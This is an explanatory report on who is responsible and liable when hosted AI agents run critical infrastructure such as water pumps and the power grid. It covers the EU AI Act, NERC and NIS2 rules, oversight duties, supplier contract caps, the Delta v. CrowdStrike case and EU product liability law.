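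Replacing an optimiser with a language model is surely a significant change, while correcting a spelling mistake on the control-room screen is not. Nightly retraining by the same method probably leaves the design alone, although small changes can add up. Changing the penalty for low tanks is harder to classify, because it might alter only one number in the code but it changes how the agent weighs safety against cost.

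Under the Act, planned changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider described them in the original conformity assessment. An exempt agent may never have had such an assessment, in which case there would be no approved plan to compare its changes with.

The exemption could also lead a provider to put off a safer design, because releasing it would bring the full set of duties. If fitting the agent to another network isn't a design change, a utility that signs up in 2029 could receive an agent that has never had to meet the high-risk requirements.

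The provider can prepare by keeping a complete copy of the version in use on 1 December 2027, with its scores, training method and instructions. It can then compare each later version with that copy and record why it considers the design unchanged. The water company should ask to see those records, because its own duties begin when the exemption ends.

### What the provider must do

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk agent to run a risk management process for as long as the agent is in service. The provider must identify risks from normal use and foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and test the agent against metrics chosen in advance. For the pressure-keeping agent, foreseeable misuse would include a utility raising a pipe's pressure limit without an engineer's approval and then continuing to use the agent. Other articles require suitable training data, automatic logs, and adequate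 accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The provider must also write technical documentation for regulators and instructions for its customer. The instructions must cover the agent's accuracy, its known risks, the circumstances in which it could become dangerous, and the ways people can oversee it. This gives the water company a right to information that it might otherwise have to negotiate for.

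Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the agent so that people can understand its limits, notice when it behaves strangely, override it and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. The provider can build oversight measures into the agent or specify measures for the operator to put in place, such as a stop control at the water company's gateway. All measures must suit the risk, the context and the agent's degree of autonomy.

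Under Article 14, the water company's agent can keep acting every five minutes without a person approving each setting, provided that the oversight measures work. Stopping it must also leave the system in a safe state, which here means returning the pumps to the old tank-level rules. The experiments with control-room staff and software testers give good reason to doubt that a stop button alone is enough.

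For infrastructure agents, the provider normally carries out the conformity assessment without an outside inspector. It then signs a declaration, applies the CE mark and registers the agent with a national authority. Self-assessment saves time, but the water company may be the first outsider to examine the evidence, so it should ask for the test results as well as the declaration.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the agent's performance after sale, throughout its life. Because the provider runs the agent, it may already hold most of this data, which is one way hosting makes compliance easier. It will still need the operator to report things it cannot see, such as a broken valve. The Commission must publish guidance on plans for this monitoring, with a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the infrastructure duties begin. The Act also sets deadlines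 for reporting serious incidents.

If the provider builds its agent on another company's general AI model, the two must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the model supplier will give. This partly makes up for the water company usually having no contract with the model supplier. The 2026 amendments made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the lower figure is the maximum.

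Under the amended Act, national authorities supervise critical infrastructure agents, even when the same company makes both the agent and the general-purpose model it runs on. In many other fields, the EU's AI Office supervises such agents.

### What the operator must do

Article 26 contains most of the deployer's duties. The water company must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employee who needs a manager's permission to stop the agent at 02:00 probably lacks the authority, and one who is also answering customers' calls may lack the support.

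A provider could write impractical instructions. If the instructions require a trained person to check every setting, the water company will either break the Act each night or lose the benefit of the agent. The company could object, since the Act expects the provider to choose oversight measures that are appropriate for the deployer, but objecting is much easier before signing the contract.

The operator must monitor the agent and tell the provider about relevant problems. If it has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may create a risk to health or safety, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority without undue delay. It must also ensure that input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative. Tank levels come from the water company's own gauges, so the company can't rely entirely on the provider's error checks to catch a frozen gauge.

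Both companies must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. In a hosted service, each may have only part of the record. The provider has the agent's predictions and the commands it sent, while the water company's gateway records which commands arrived and whether it accepted them, so the contract should give each company access to the other's logs.

Article 27 often requires deployers that provide public services to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it, but it exempts critical infrastructure. The water company therefore has no duty under that article to check whether its agent tends to save money by letting the tanks of a few poorer villages run low. The provider must consider fundamental rights in its risk management, but it may not know who lives near each tank. The water company can check this in an afternoon with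 a map, and it would be sensible to do so anyway.

Whether or not an agent is high-risk, providers and deployers must take measures to support the AI literacy of the staff who work with their systems. The 2026 amendments weakened this rule, which previously required companies to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. For the energy-saving agent, this may be the only duty in the Act that affects the water company in practice.

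### How an operator becomes the provider

Under Article 25, an operator takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk agent, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

Rebranding could happen if the water company offered its pressure-keeping agent to neighbouring utilities under its own name, though a contract can then assign the duties differently. Modification is less likely with a hosted agent because the operator usually can't alter the code. But if the water company can change the agent's scores through a settings page, a large enough change might count as modification. The provider should state which settings its assessment covers and block the others.

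Changing the purpose is the easiest mistake to make. Suppose the water company buys the energy-saving agent and, two years later, a pressure switch fails at one station. Replacing it would cost £4,000, and the agent has never exceeded the limit, so a manager decides to rely on the agent instead. The software hasn't changed, but the company is now using it to keep a pipe safe, so the company may have become the provider of a high-risk system.

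The original company then stops being the legal provider of that system. It must normally help the new provider by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the agent can fail, and giving access for testing. But it has no such duty if it clearly stated beforehand that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system, and many providers will probably put this in their contracts.

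This division works badly for a hosted service because the water company would be responsible for the conformity of software it cannot inspect, while the original provider would still run and update it. The company would have to restore the separate protection, persuade the provider to support the new use, or stop using the agent at that station. Its maintenance procedure should therefore require someone to check the agent's permitted uses before anyone removes or bypasses a safety device. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

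## Can an operator pass its regulatory duties to a provider?

An operator usually cannot pass its regulatory duties to a provider. It can pay another company to do almost any of its work, but it keeps the licence or registration and must still answer to the regulator. If a hosted agent drains half the water company's tanks, the regulator will ask the water company why its customers had no supply. A fault in the provider's software may explain the failure, but it is not a defence. A contract can give the company a claim against its provider, but it doesn't bind the regulator.

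Some laws also regulate certain providers directly. This adds a second answerable company and leaves the operator's own duties in place.

### Who answers for the North American grid?

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. They become binding in the US when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Companies register with NERC according to what they do, such as transmission operators, which run part of the network, and generator operators, which run power plants or large batteries. Each standard binds only the kinds of registered company it lists, so an unregistered software company has no duties under it, even if its software makes decisions for a company that does.

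TOP-001, the standard on transmission operations, requires each transmission operator to keep its area reliable through its own actions or by instructing others. The operator can hire a provider to work out those actions, but if a line then overloads, NERC will pursue the operator.

Duties can move between companies only by a written agreement in which two registered companies divide the requirements of a function, and each then answers to NERC for its share. A provider that wholly ran a fleet of batteries might have to register as a generator operator even without such an agreement. Registration brings audits and possible fines, so a software company has a good reason to remain a supplier. Emerald AI, whose software helps data centres cut their power use when the grid is short of power, told Utility Dive that it does not directly control the operations of either the data centres or the utilities,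 and that "utilities retain full dispatch authority".

NERC's supply-chain standard, CIP-013, also puts the work on the operator. An operator buying systems for its more important sites must have a plan for vendor risks, including how vendors will report security incidents and how the operator will control their remote access. NERC is revising the standard on FERC's orders, but according to NERC (2026), each "Responsible Entity", the registered company that must comply, will still design its own programme.

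Under the version of CIP-013 that this revision builds on, auditors checking whether an operator has carried out its plan do not consider the actual contract terms or the vendor's performance. An operator can therefore comply by asking for the right promises, even if the vendor refuses to make them or later breaks them. Nobody answers to NERC for a broken promise, though it would be harsh to punish an operator for its vendor's breach.

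### Evidence on someone else's computers

CIP-013 is one of the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) security standards. The stricter standards cover devices that could disturb the grid within 15 minutes if they failed or were misused. An agent that commands large batteries every five minutes would meet that test if it ran on the operator's own server.

A hosted agent doesn't run on any device that the operator can identify. Folkerth, who is helping to draft NERC's cloud rules but speaks only for himself, concludes that device-based standards cannot apply to cloud services (Folkerth (2026), in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services*). The operator is still bound by the standards but has no way to show that it has met their requirements.

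Tom Alrich, who blogs about the CIP standards, writes in Energy Central's *What cloud risks does CIP need to address* that more than 100 requirements and sub-requirements apply to the systems that matter most to the grid, and that cloud companies cannot supply the evidence of compliance. When software is hosted, he expects that the provider will have to supply most of that evidence.

Operators can send information to a provider more easily than they can accept commands from one. NERC has revised two standards so that operators may store sensitive information about grid systems in the cloud, and NERC (2024) argued that other systems deserved similar treatment. *Grid Transformation*, by Texas RE, one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards, reminds operators that they must still control who can see this information.

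Some smaller companies have gone further. Folkerth reports that they already run their generation control centres in the cloud, under the lighter rules for centres that control less than 1,500 megawatts, and that they are growing past this threshold. Suppose a company controls 14 battery sites of 100 megawatts each through a hosted agent. When it connects a fifteenth, its control centre reaches 1,500 megawatts and comes under the stricter rules. The agent has not changed, but the company now needs evidence that its provider may be unable to give.

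NERC's answer is a parallel "100-series" of CIP standards. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) explains that these would set security objectives instead of prescribing controls for each device. Operators could choose between the old and new series for each system, although Folkerth says any system with a cloud component would have to use the new one. Another standard would cover cloud services, including how the operator and the service provider divide responsibility.

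None of this is in force. In August, *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026), by the training company HSI, reported that NERC had published some draft standards for informal comment and that operators had no obligations under them. NERC aims to finish the project by the end of 2027, but the industry must vote on the standards and FERC must approve them. In *Back to the “Definitions Wars”?*, Alrich doubts that they will pass as drafted. He argues that the new definition sensibly keeps the 15-minute test but depends on two terms that the drafters have not defined, "cyber service" and "system".

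These drafts cover security rather than an agent's competence to run the grid, and AI is only one reason for them. According to Buchanan (2026), in *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap*, NERC's CIP Roadmap, published in January 2026, was meant to test the standards against new risks, including AI. Folkerth quotes a passage from the roadmap that lists AI among the areas where cloud use is growing.

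### Europe regulates some providers as well

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, covers both the operator that uses a hosted service and the company that provides it. Member states apply the directive through their own laws. It treats energy, drinking water, transport and digital infrastructure as critical sectors. According to its preamble, a company's duties apply whether it maintains its systems itself or outsources the work.

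Article 21 requires the operator to manage security risks in its supply chain, taking account of each direct supplier's weaknesses and security practices. Under Article 20, the operator's management body must approve the security measures, oversee them and take training. Member states must be able to hold members of that body liable for breaches. A director of the water company therefore can't avoid responsibility for the agent's security by leaving it to the provider and claiming ignorance.

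The provider may have the same duties itself. NIS2 also covers managed service providers, defined broadly enough to include a company that remotely operates a customer's information systems. A provider whose agent runs 40 pumping stations seems to fit. If it argued that it only returns numbers for the water company's gateway to collect, it might instead count as a cloud computing service provider, which the directive also covers.

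Whether NIS2 covers a provider depends more on the provider's size than on what it is called. The directive generally excludes companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets. A start-up with 30 employees and €6 million in turnover could run pumps for 25 water companies and still be excluded, unless a member state had special grounds to include it. No regulator would examine the start-up directly, and each customer would have to examine it separately.

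A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in a member state where it offers its service. Within the EU, the country of the provider's main establishment supervises it. If the water company is in Portugal and its provider is in Ireland, the Portuguese authority supervises the company and the Irish authority supervises the provider. An inquiry into one night of faulty pumping might need both authorities.

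NIS2 covers the security of information systems, so a badly chosen penalty for low tank levels falls largely outside it. That kind of mistake is covered by the AI Act, but mostly for high-risk agents.

### Britain, Australia and Montana

The same rule applies in Britain. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 place security duties on operators of essential services, and under the NCSC's assessment framework for them, operators remain responsible when they outsource. In May 2025 Ofgem, which regulates energy in Great Britain, published guidance on the ethical use of AI. The guidance recommends good practice in governance, risk management and staff competence but adds no legal duties, so an energy company that uses an agent must still meet its existing licence conditions.

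The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which the British government introduced in November 2025, would extend regulation to companies that operators depend on. As introduced, it covers medium and large managed service providers and would let regulators designate critical suppliers. It also covers companies that remotely control at least 300 megawatts of electrical load through smart appliances such as car chargers. This threshold is based on how much load a company controls, which is a better measure of a hosted agent's importance than the company's number of employees. Many of the details depend on later regulations, so buyers will need to check which duties are in force.

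In Australia, the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 requires those responsible for critical assets to maintain and follow a risk management programme, including a process for supply-chain hazards. *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a factsheet from the country's infrastructure security regulator, CISC, applies this requirement to AI. It gives companies broad discretion over how they manage hazards but advises them to "avoid reliance on AI output data for critical systems". It also says that a person should oversee any decision that AI informs, and that companies should consider whether a foreign government could compel the vendor to disclose data and whether to host the model themselves.

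The factsheet is not law, so an operator could still use a hosted agent and justify that choice in its risk programme. The Act also covers some businesses that store or process critical data for infrastructure companies, so the provider may have duties of its own.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits government restrictions on computing, but one section covers critical infrastructure that a "critical artificial intelligence system" wholly or partly controls. The deployer must develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST. A plan prepared under federal requirements satisfies this requirement.

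In a hosted service, the deployer is most naturally the operator. The section is unusual because it addresses AI that controls infrastructure, but it requires little. The operator writes the policy after deployment, so the agent could be running the pumps before the policy is finished. The section also does not require a person to approve the agent's decisions or the provider to submit to inspection.

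### New York's audit

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission began auditing how gas, water and electric utilities use AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). Utilities must file a full inventory of their AI uses and disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted governance frameworks. They must report twice a year and say whether each model is classical machine learning or generative AI (The News International, 2026, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*). The first filings were due within 60 days, around mid-November.

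According to Utility Dive, the order defines an AI system as one that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments", which would include the water company's agent. The commission's concerns include cyberattacks, misconfiguration and "functional brittleness", a term that fits an optimiser that fails after someone replaces a pump.

The order contains no findings about how well any utility manages its AI. The regulators' main factual admission is that they do not know how widely utilities use the technology. National Grid said publicly that it was reviewing the inquiry and would provide the inventory, and pointed to its existing policies on customer data and regulatory compliance. Consolidated Edison's public response described uses such as mapping and detecting equipment faults early. Neither company mentioned software that controls equipment.

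An inventory could easily omit the most important facts about a hosted agent, because an entry such as "Pump optimisation, machine learning" would be accurate for both an advisory tool and an agent that acts. The commission would learn much more by asking the utilities it regulates whether the system operates equipment without staff action, and whose computers make the decisions. Whether the utilities can answer further questions, such as how the agent weighs tank levels against electricity prices, depends on what their contracts entitle them to know.

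### What can a regulator inspect?

If a provider falls within the scope of NIS2, authorities can inspect its premises, order security audits, and demand documents and evidence. They supervise the largest companies continuously but usually wait for signs of a breach before examining medium-sized ones.

NERC has no comparable authority over an unregistered provider. In Energy Central's *How will NERC entities assess their CSPs*, Alrich notes that cloud companies are outside the direct jurisdiction of both NERC and FERC. Energy Central's *Will NERC have to audit the CSPs* describes an earlier plan for the cloud rules, which included a standard whose requirements would "apply" to cloud companies but left the registered operator responsible for compliance. NERC's drafters dropped that plan in August 2025 in favour of the 100-series.

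NERC considers the current coverage too narrow. Its vice president of engineering and standards, quoted by the American Public Power Association, calls it a security risk that some third-party operators and other grid participants are not subject to the stricter CIP standards.

Where the regulator has no direct access, the operator has to secure it through its contract with the provider. Suppose an auditor asks a battery operator to prove that nobody changed its agent without permission on 3 March. Only the provider has the record of who altered the software. If the contract doesn't require the provider to keep that record and hand it over, the operator may fail the audit even though nothing improper happened. Morgan Lewis lists the terms that operators may need, including audit and information rights, log retention, notice of changes and oversight of subcontractors.

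Separate audits by every customer would be wasteful, and Alrich predicts that cloud companies would never agree to them. He proposes a single annual audit by NERC and its regional bodies. A shared audit makes sense for hosted agents too, because otherwise 25 water companies would ask the same provider the same questions about the same software. It could show how the provider tests its updates, but not whether the limits at one company's stations suit that company's ageing pipes.

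### One answerable company

The case for keeping duties with the operator is partly practical. When customers lose their water, the regulator needs one company that must restore the supply and explain what happened. If the duty moved with each contract, the regulator would first have to read the contract, and perhaps wait while the operator, provider and model supplier disputed who was responsible. An operator could also escape a duty by hiring a small provider that couldn't pay a fine. The operator also chose the agent, can refuse to connect it, and knows details of the network such as which tank serves a hospital.

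The argument against leaving these duties with the operator is that it may have to answer for decisions it cannot examine. A water company can see that the agent let its tanks run low, but the weighting that caused this is on the provider's computers. A large electricity company might insist on seeing it, but a regional water company with only one possible supplier has little leverage, and a fine would punish it for a fault it could not have found. The provider has no regulator to satisfy, so the fine would affect it only through its contract or reputation.

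Defenders of the rule can reply that operators are free not to buy an agent they cannot examine. This argument is persuasive if the agent only saves electricity, but less so once staff shortages or the disappearance of older products leave operators no realistic alternative. Folkerth says that some security tools that run on operators' own equipment are already becoming less capable and more expensive than their cloud versions.

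The better arrangement keeps the operator fully answerable to the public and gives the regulator its own access to important providers. NIS2 comes closest to this for security. It gives providers duties of their own without reducing the operator's. Its weakness is the size threshold, which can exclude a small provider that many customers depend on.

### Commands without a certified person

Even where it is clear which company is answerable, NERC's certification rules cover only some of the jobs a hosted agent could take over. Standard PER-003 requires the companies that run the transmission network and balance supply with demand to fill their real-time control positions with people who hold a NERC certificate. Staff at generator operators don't need one, although some must have training. A hosted agent that dispatches batteries for their owner therefore doesn't replace anyone who needs a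 certificate, but one that switches transmission lines would take over part of a certified person's job.

PER-003 covers who fills the positions but doesn't expressly require a certified person to choose each command, so a control room could have certified staff at every desk while an agent issued most of the instructions. Automated control has a respectable precedent in the software that has adjusted power plants' output every few seconds for decades to balance supply and demand, but that software follows a formula that engineers can check. An agent that chooses which line to disconnect exercises the kind of judgement that the certificate is meant to test.

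NERC also defines an "Operating Instruction" as a command from operating personnel. Read literally, this excludes a command that an agent issues by itself. Such a command might then fall outside both the duty to obey Operating Instructions and the rules that make people repeat spoken instructions back to prevent misunderstandings. A power plant that received an unusual command from a transmission operator's agent would have to work out whether the law required it to comply. The transmission operator can avoid this doubt by having a certified person confirm any agent command that another company must carry out.

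Water regulation has a similar gap. Under US federal guidelines for state certification schemes, staff who make decisions about water quality or quantity that affect public health should hold a certificate, and a certified person should be available on every shift. The invented company could have a certified person on duty all night while its agent made nearly every decision about quantity.

The rules on access are also written for people. CIP-004 requires background checks and training for individuals with access to important grid systems. An agent has no background to check, and a provider's engineer who retrains it might influence the grid without logging in to the operator's systems. NERC's *Meeting Notes* (2025) show that the drafters found it difficult to apply such requirements to cloud services generally. The plan they later dropped would have left some personnel requirements to contracts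 and exempted outside staff whom the operator had not authorised.

Alrich opposes closing the gap by treating agents as vetted employees. In Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*, he argues that nobody can audit a large language model beforehand or be sure its supplier has permanently fixed a fault, so an AI agent should never control the grid. His argument is strong for language models but weaker for an optimiser, whose objectives and limits engineers can read even if they cannot follow every prediction. He also says the grid needs 100% certainty, a standard that certified people don't meet either.

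He sees no problem under the CIP standards if a language model advises an authorised person who then acts, because the model itself has no effect on the grid within 15 minutes. The legal position therefore depends heavily on whether a person approves the command. The strict standards may apply if the agent sends a command itself, but may not if a tired, certified employee accepts the same command after two seconds with very little judgement.

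A certificate is also a poor model for approving software. NERC's certificates last three years, which is reasonable for people because their competence usually changes slowly, but an agent that retrains every night may behave differently the next day. Regulators would do better to require tests of each important version, a record of which version issued each command, and a certified person with the authority to stop the agent. Most of the rules described here do not yet require all three, so an operator has to write them into its own procedures and its contract with the provider.

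## Who pays when the agent causes damage?

The operator and its customers usually bear most of the loss. The provider's contract limits how much the operator can recover from the provider, and customers seldom receive full compensation for interrupted service. People who are injured or whose homes are damaged have stronger claims, and in the EU a new product liability law lets them claim from the makers of hosted software.

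Suppose the water company's agent lets the tanks run low, then starts too many pumps at once and bursts a main. Two towns lose their water for two days, and the losses total €12 million. The company itself spends €2 million on repairs, overtime and tankers of drinking water. Its customers lose €9 million, mostly because cafés and factories have to close. The remaining €1 million is for injury and property damage to residents whose homes flood or who fall ill after dirty water enters the empty pipes.

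### What the contracts promise

The water company has a contract with the provider, which has its own contracts with a cloud host and perhaps a model supplier. Those suppliers' standard terms may forbid this use. For example, OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions in critical infrastructure without human review. A provider that built its pumping agent on an OpenAI model would have to argue that a five-minute pump setting is not high-stakes, or that a weekly check of the logs counts as review, and either argument would be hard to defend after a burst main.

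Google Cloud's standard terms have long barred uses in which a failure could be expected to cause death, injury or property damage, such as running nuclear plants or air traffic control. Under Siemens' standard agreement for its industrial software, the products are not designed for high-risk systems that depend on them, which can include critical infrastructure. A customer who uses them in such systems must cover Siemens' losses if somebody sues. Suppliers often revise these terms, so the water company should ask the provider which versions apply and get written confirmation that they allow this use.

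Warranties, the supplier's promises about quality, tend to be modest. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company whose software runs on its customers' computers, typically promises that its cloud services will meet general industry standards and work materially as documented. If the supplier's documentation says the agent will produce a setting for each station every five minutes, the supplier met that warranty on the night of the burst, because the agent did so. A guarantee of 99.9% availability would not help the customer either, because the agent was available all night.

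CrowdStrike generally indemnifies customers against claims that its products infringe intellectual property, but that kind of indemnity wouldn't cover damage such as a flooded street. With one of its services, it also offers a limited warranty that covers some of the customer's costs after a security breach, and it has bought insurance in case it has to pay. A provider of agents that control pumps could offer a similar warranty for flood damage and insure itself in the same way.

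The liability cap usually matters most. The standard terms of AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic cap their liability at roughly what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and chief executive quoted by Security Management, says most cybersecurity vendors' contracts exclude or cap damages for this kind of loss, so a customer who wins in court may get very little. If the water company pays €250,000 a year for its agent, a 12-month cap would leave it to cover at least €1.75 million of its own €2 million loss.

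A larger customer might negotiate a cap of €1 million. But contracts commonly also exclude "indirect" or "consequential" losses, and lawyers can argue for years about what those words cover. The cost of repairing the water main is probably a direct loss, while money that the water company pays to café owners may not be. The provider faces similar limits when it claims against its own suppliers. If it pays €40,000 a year for a general model, it may recover only about that much when the model causes the failure, so it pays most of the €1 million itself.

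Courts don't enforce every cap. In England, for example, a business cannot limit its liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and many other limits in standard terms must be reasonable. The law gives much less protection against financial losses between two large companies.

### Delta v. CrowdStrike

Delta Air Lines' lawsuit against CrowdStrike is the most prominent test of such a cap. The software was a security product, not an agent, but the case concerns a remote supplier whose faulty update took effect at thousands of organisations at once.

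On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a configuration update for its Falcon software that crashed Windows computers. The update disabled more than eight million devices, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. Delta reset 40,000 servers by hand, cancelled about 7,000 flights and took five days to restore service, while American and United were almost back to normal within three. Delta puts its loss at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel, according to KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*.

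CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, put the company's liability at less than $10 million in a letter reported in Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). The companies' June 2022 contract limits liability and excludes indirect and consequential damages. Carlinsky has since said the contract caps any remaining claims in the "single-digit-millions of dollars", according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. If he is right, Delta can recover less than 2% of what it says it lost.

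Delta sued in Georgia in October 2024. To avoid the cap, it needed claims that did not depend on the contract. Georgia's economic loss rule makes such claims difficult, because it generally stops a company from suing in tort, the law of civil wrongs, over financial losses its contract already covers.

On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed two such claims to continue. The first was gross negligence, which is more serious than ordinary carelessness. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer, according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*. The second was computer trespass, because Delta said CrowdStrike installed the update even though Delta had opted out of automatic updates. Ellerbe rejected the part of the fraud claim about statements made before the 2022 contract. Delta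 had already withdrawn its product liability claim.

Press accounts disagree about who won. Transportation Today reports that Judge Ellerbe dismissed the bulk of the lawsuit, while AirlineGeeks reports that she let most of it proceed. The ruling was better for CrowdStrike on the cap. Ellerbe was not persuaded by Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule, and wrote that two "sophisticated business entities" could have agreed to avoid it. In FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage*, CrowdStrike says the gross negligence claim survived only because Delta alleged a "confidential relationship", which courts rarely find in ordinary business deals.

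At that stage, a Georgia judge can dismiss a claim only if it is certain to fail. The ruling therefore did not settle whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent or how much Delta could recover. In its report for the quarter to 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike said discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, was still under way. Almost two years after the outage, neither company knew whether the cap would limit what Delta could recover.

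The water company should not count on a trespass claim if the provider runs a new version of the agent that the company refused. CrowdStrike's update changed software on Delta's computers, but a hosted agent's provider updates software on its own servers, so it may not have entered anyone else's computer without permission. The contract should therefore make running an unapproved version a breach, with a higher cap on the provider's liability or no cap.

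CrowdStrike also blames Delta for how long Delta's disruption lasted. It has pointed to Delta's old IT systems and to offers of help that Delta turned down. One Delta executive replied, "We are good for now", according to NBC Philadelphia. A provider could similarly ask why two towns went without water for two days when the water company had fallback rules and a stop button. The water company's records of its fallback drills would then be useful as evidence in court, as well as to its operators.

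### What customers can claim

The CrowdStrike outage delayed and cancelled flights, and affected travellers lost money on new flights, hotels, medication and missed work, according to Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* (2025). A group of them sued CrowdStrike for negligence and public nuisance, and a federal court in Texas dismissed the case in June 2025. The US Airline Deregulation Act (ADA) preempts, or overrides, state-law claims about airline services, and the court held that suing the software supplier instead of the airline "does not prevent ADA preemption" (order quoted in CrowdStrike, 2025). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld the dismissal in May, and the passengers asked the full court to rehear the case (Chiem, 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*).

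That law does not cover water, but the water company's customers would face other obstacles. To win a negligence claim, a café owner must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the loss. Many legal systems restrict such claims when the loss is purely financial, partly because one mistake can cost thousands of businesses money. The owner would also need technical records that only the two companies hold.

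Utilities often have additional protection. In 1928, New York's highest court rejected a claim against a water company whose hydrants lacked the pressure to stop a fire from destroying a warehouse. The company had promised the water to the city, and the judges did not want it to owe a duty to everyone who might need a hydrant. The same court used similar reasoning to reject a claim by a tenant who fell on the dark stairs of his building during New York City's 1977 blackout. The electricity company's contract for lighting the stairs was with the landlord, so it owed the tenant no duty, even though another case had established that it was grossly negligent. Many American utilities also have regulator-approved terms of service that limit their own customers' claims against them.

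The argument for these limits is that a utility must serve everyone at a regulated price and would have to charge all its customers more to insure against every closed factory. The limits also mean that the utility doesn't bear the full cost of a failure when it decides how much to spend on preventing one.

In England, a water company is liable for most damage from water that escapes from its mains, whether or not it was careless. A householder with a flooded kitchen can therefore claim without knowing whether an AI agent was involved. Customers who only lose their supply normally receive fixed payments, which would cover little of a factory's losses from a two-day closure.

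### Hosted software as a product

The European Union's 2024 directive *Liability for defective products* makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if nobody was careless. It replaces a 1985 law and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must put it into national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

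Hosted software counts as a product, because the directive's preamble covers software "irrespective of the mode of its supply", including software supplied through the cloud or as a service. An AI provider under the EU AI Act counts as a manufacturer. The directive does not cover services as such, so if the provider's engineers worked out the pump settings themselves and phoned them through to the control room, an injured resident would need another kind of claim.

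Water and electricity are products too. If dirty water makes a resident ill, the resident may be able to claim from both the water company, as the maker of defective water, and the provider, as the maker of a defective agent. When both are liable for the same damage, the resident can recover the whole amount from either. A supply failure is probably different, because water that never arrives is not a defective product.

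Only individuals can claim under the directive, although an insurer that has compensated an injured person can take over that person's claim. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of data not used for work. It does not cover purely financial loss. Of the €12 million in the example, it therefore covers at most the €1 million of injury and property damage. The water company cannot use it to recover its repair bill, nor can a café owner recover two days' lost takings.

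A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which could be very hard with software on a provider's servers. To make this easier, the directive lets the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

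Even after disclosure, the evidence may be so complicated that the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or a causal link. The court must then presume the defect or link if the claimant shows that it is likely. A resident would not have to explain how the agent's neural networks chose the pump settings. The provider can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the pipe would have burst at normal pressure.

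Hosting also deprives the provider of a useful defence. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the cause was software, or a missing safety update, within its control. A hosted agent always remains within the provider's control. The provider can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence. The water company's carelessness does not reduce what the provider owes an injured resident, although the two companies can dispute their shares afterwards.

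Neither a contract nor national law can cap the amount that an injured person recovers, but a contract may affect which company ends up paying. If the water company compensates a resident and then seeks the money from the provider, whether the €1 million cap applies will depend on national law. The parties should specify in the contract whether the cap covers such reimbursements, because the repair bill alone could use it up.

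An agent already in service on 9 December 2026 starts under the old law. But the directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one, even if continuous learning caused the modification. Unless product safety law sets a different threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also affects the hazard. Replacing an optimiser with a language model would probably qualify, but nightly retraining that the provider planned for probably would not.

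In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law for losses outside the directive. This AI Liability Directive dealt with claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. It could have helped companies as well as people, and covered any loss that national law recognised. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A factory that loses its water must still rely on its contract and national law.

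### Who insures the agent?

Even a strong legal claim is worth little if the provider cannot pay. A start-up with 30 employees could go bankrupt over one burst water main, so the water company should ask for proof of insurance as well as a higher liability cap.

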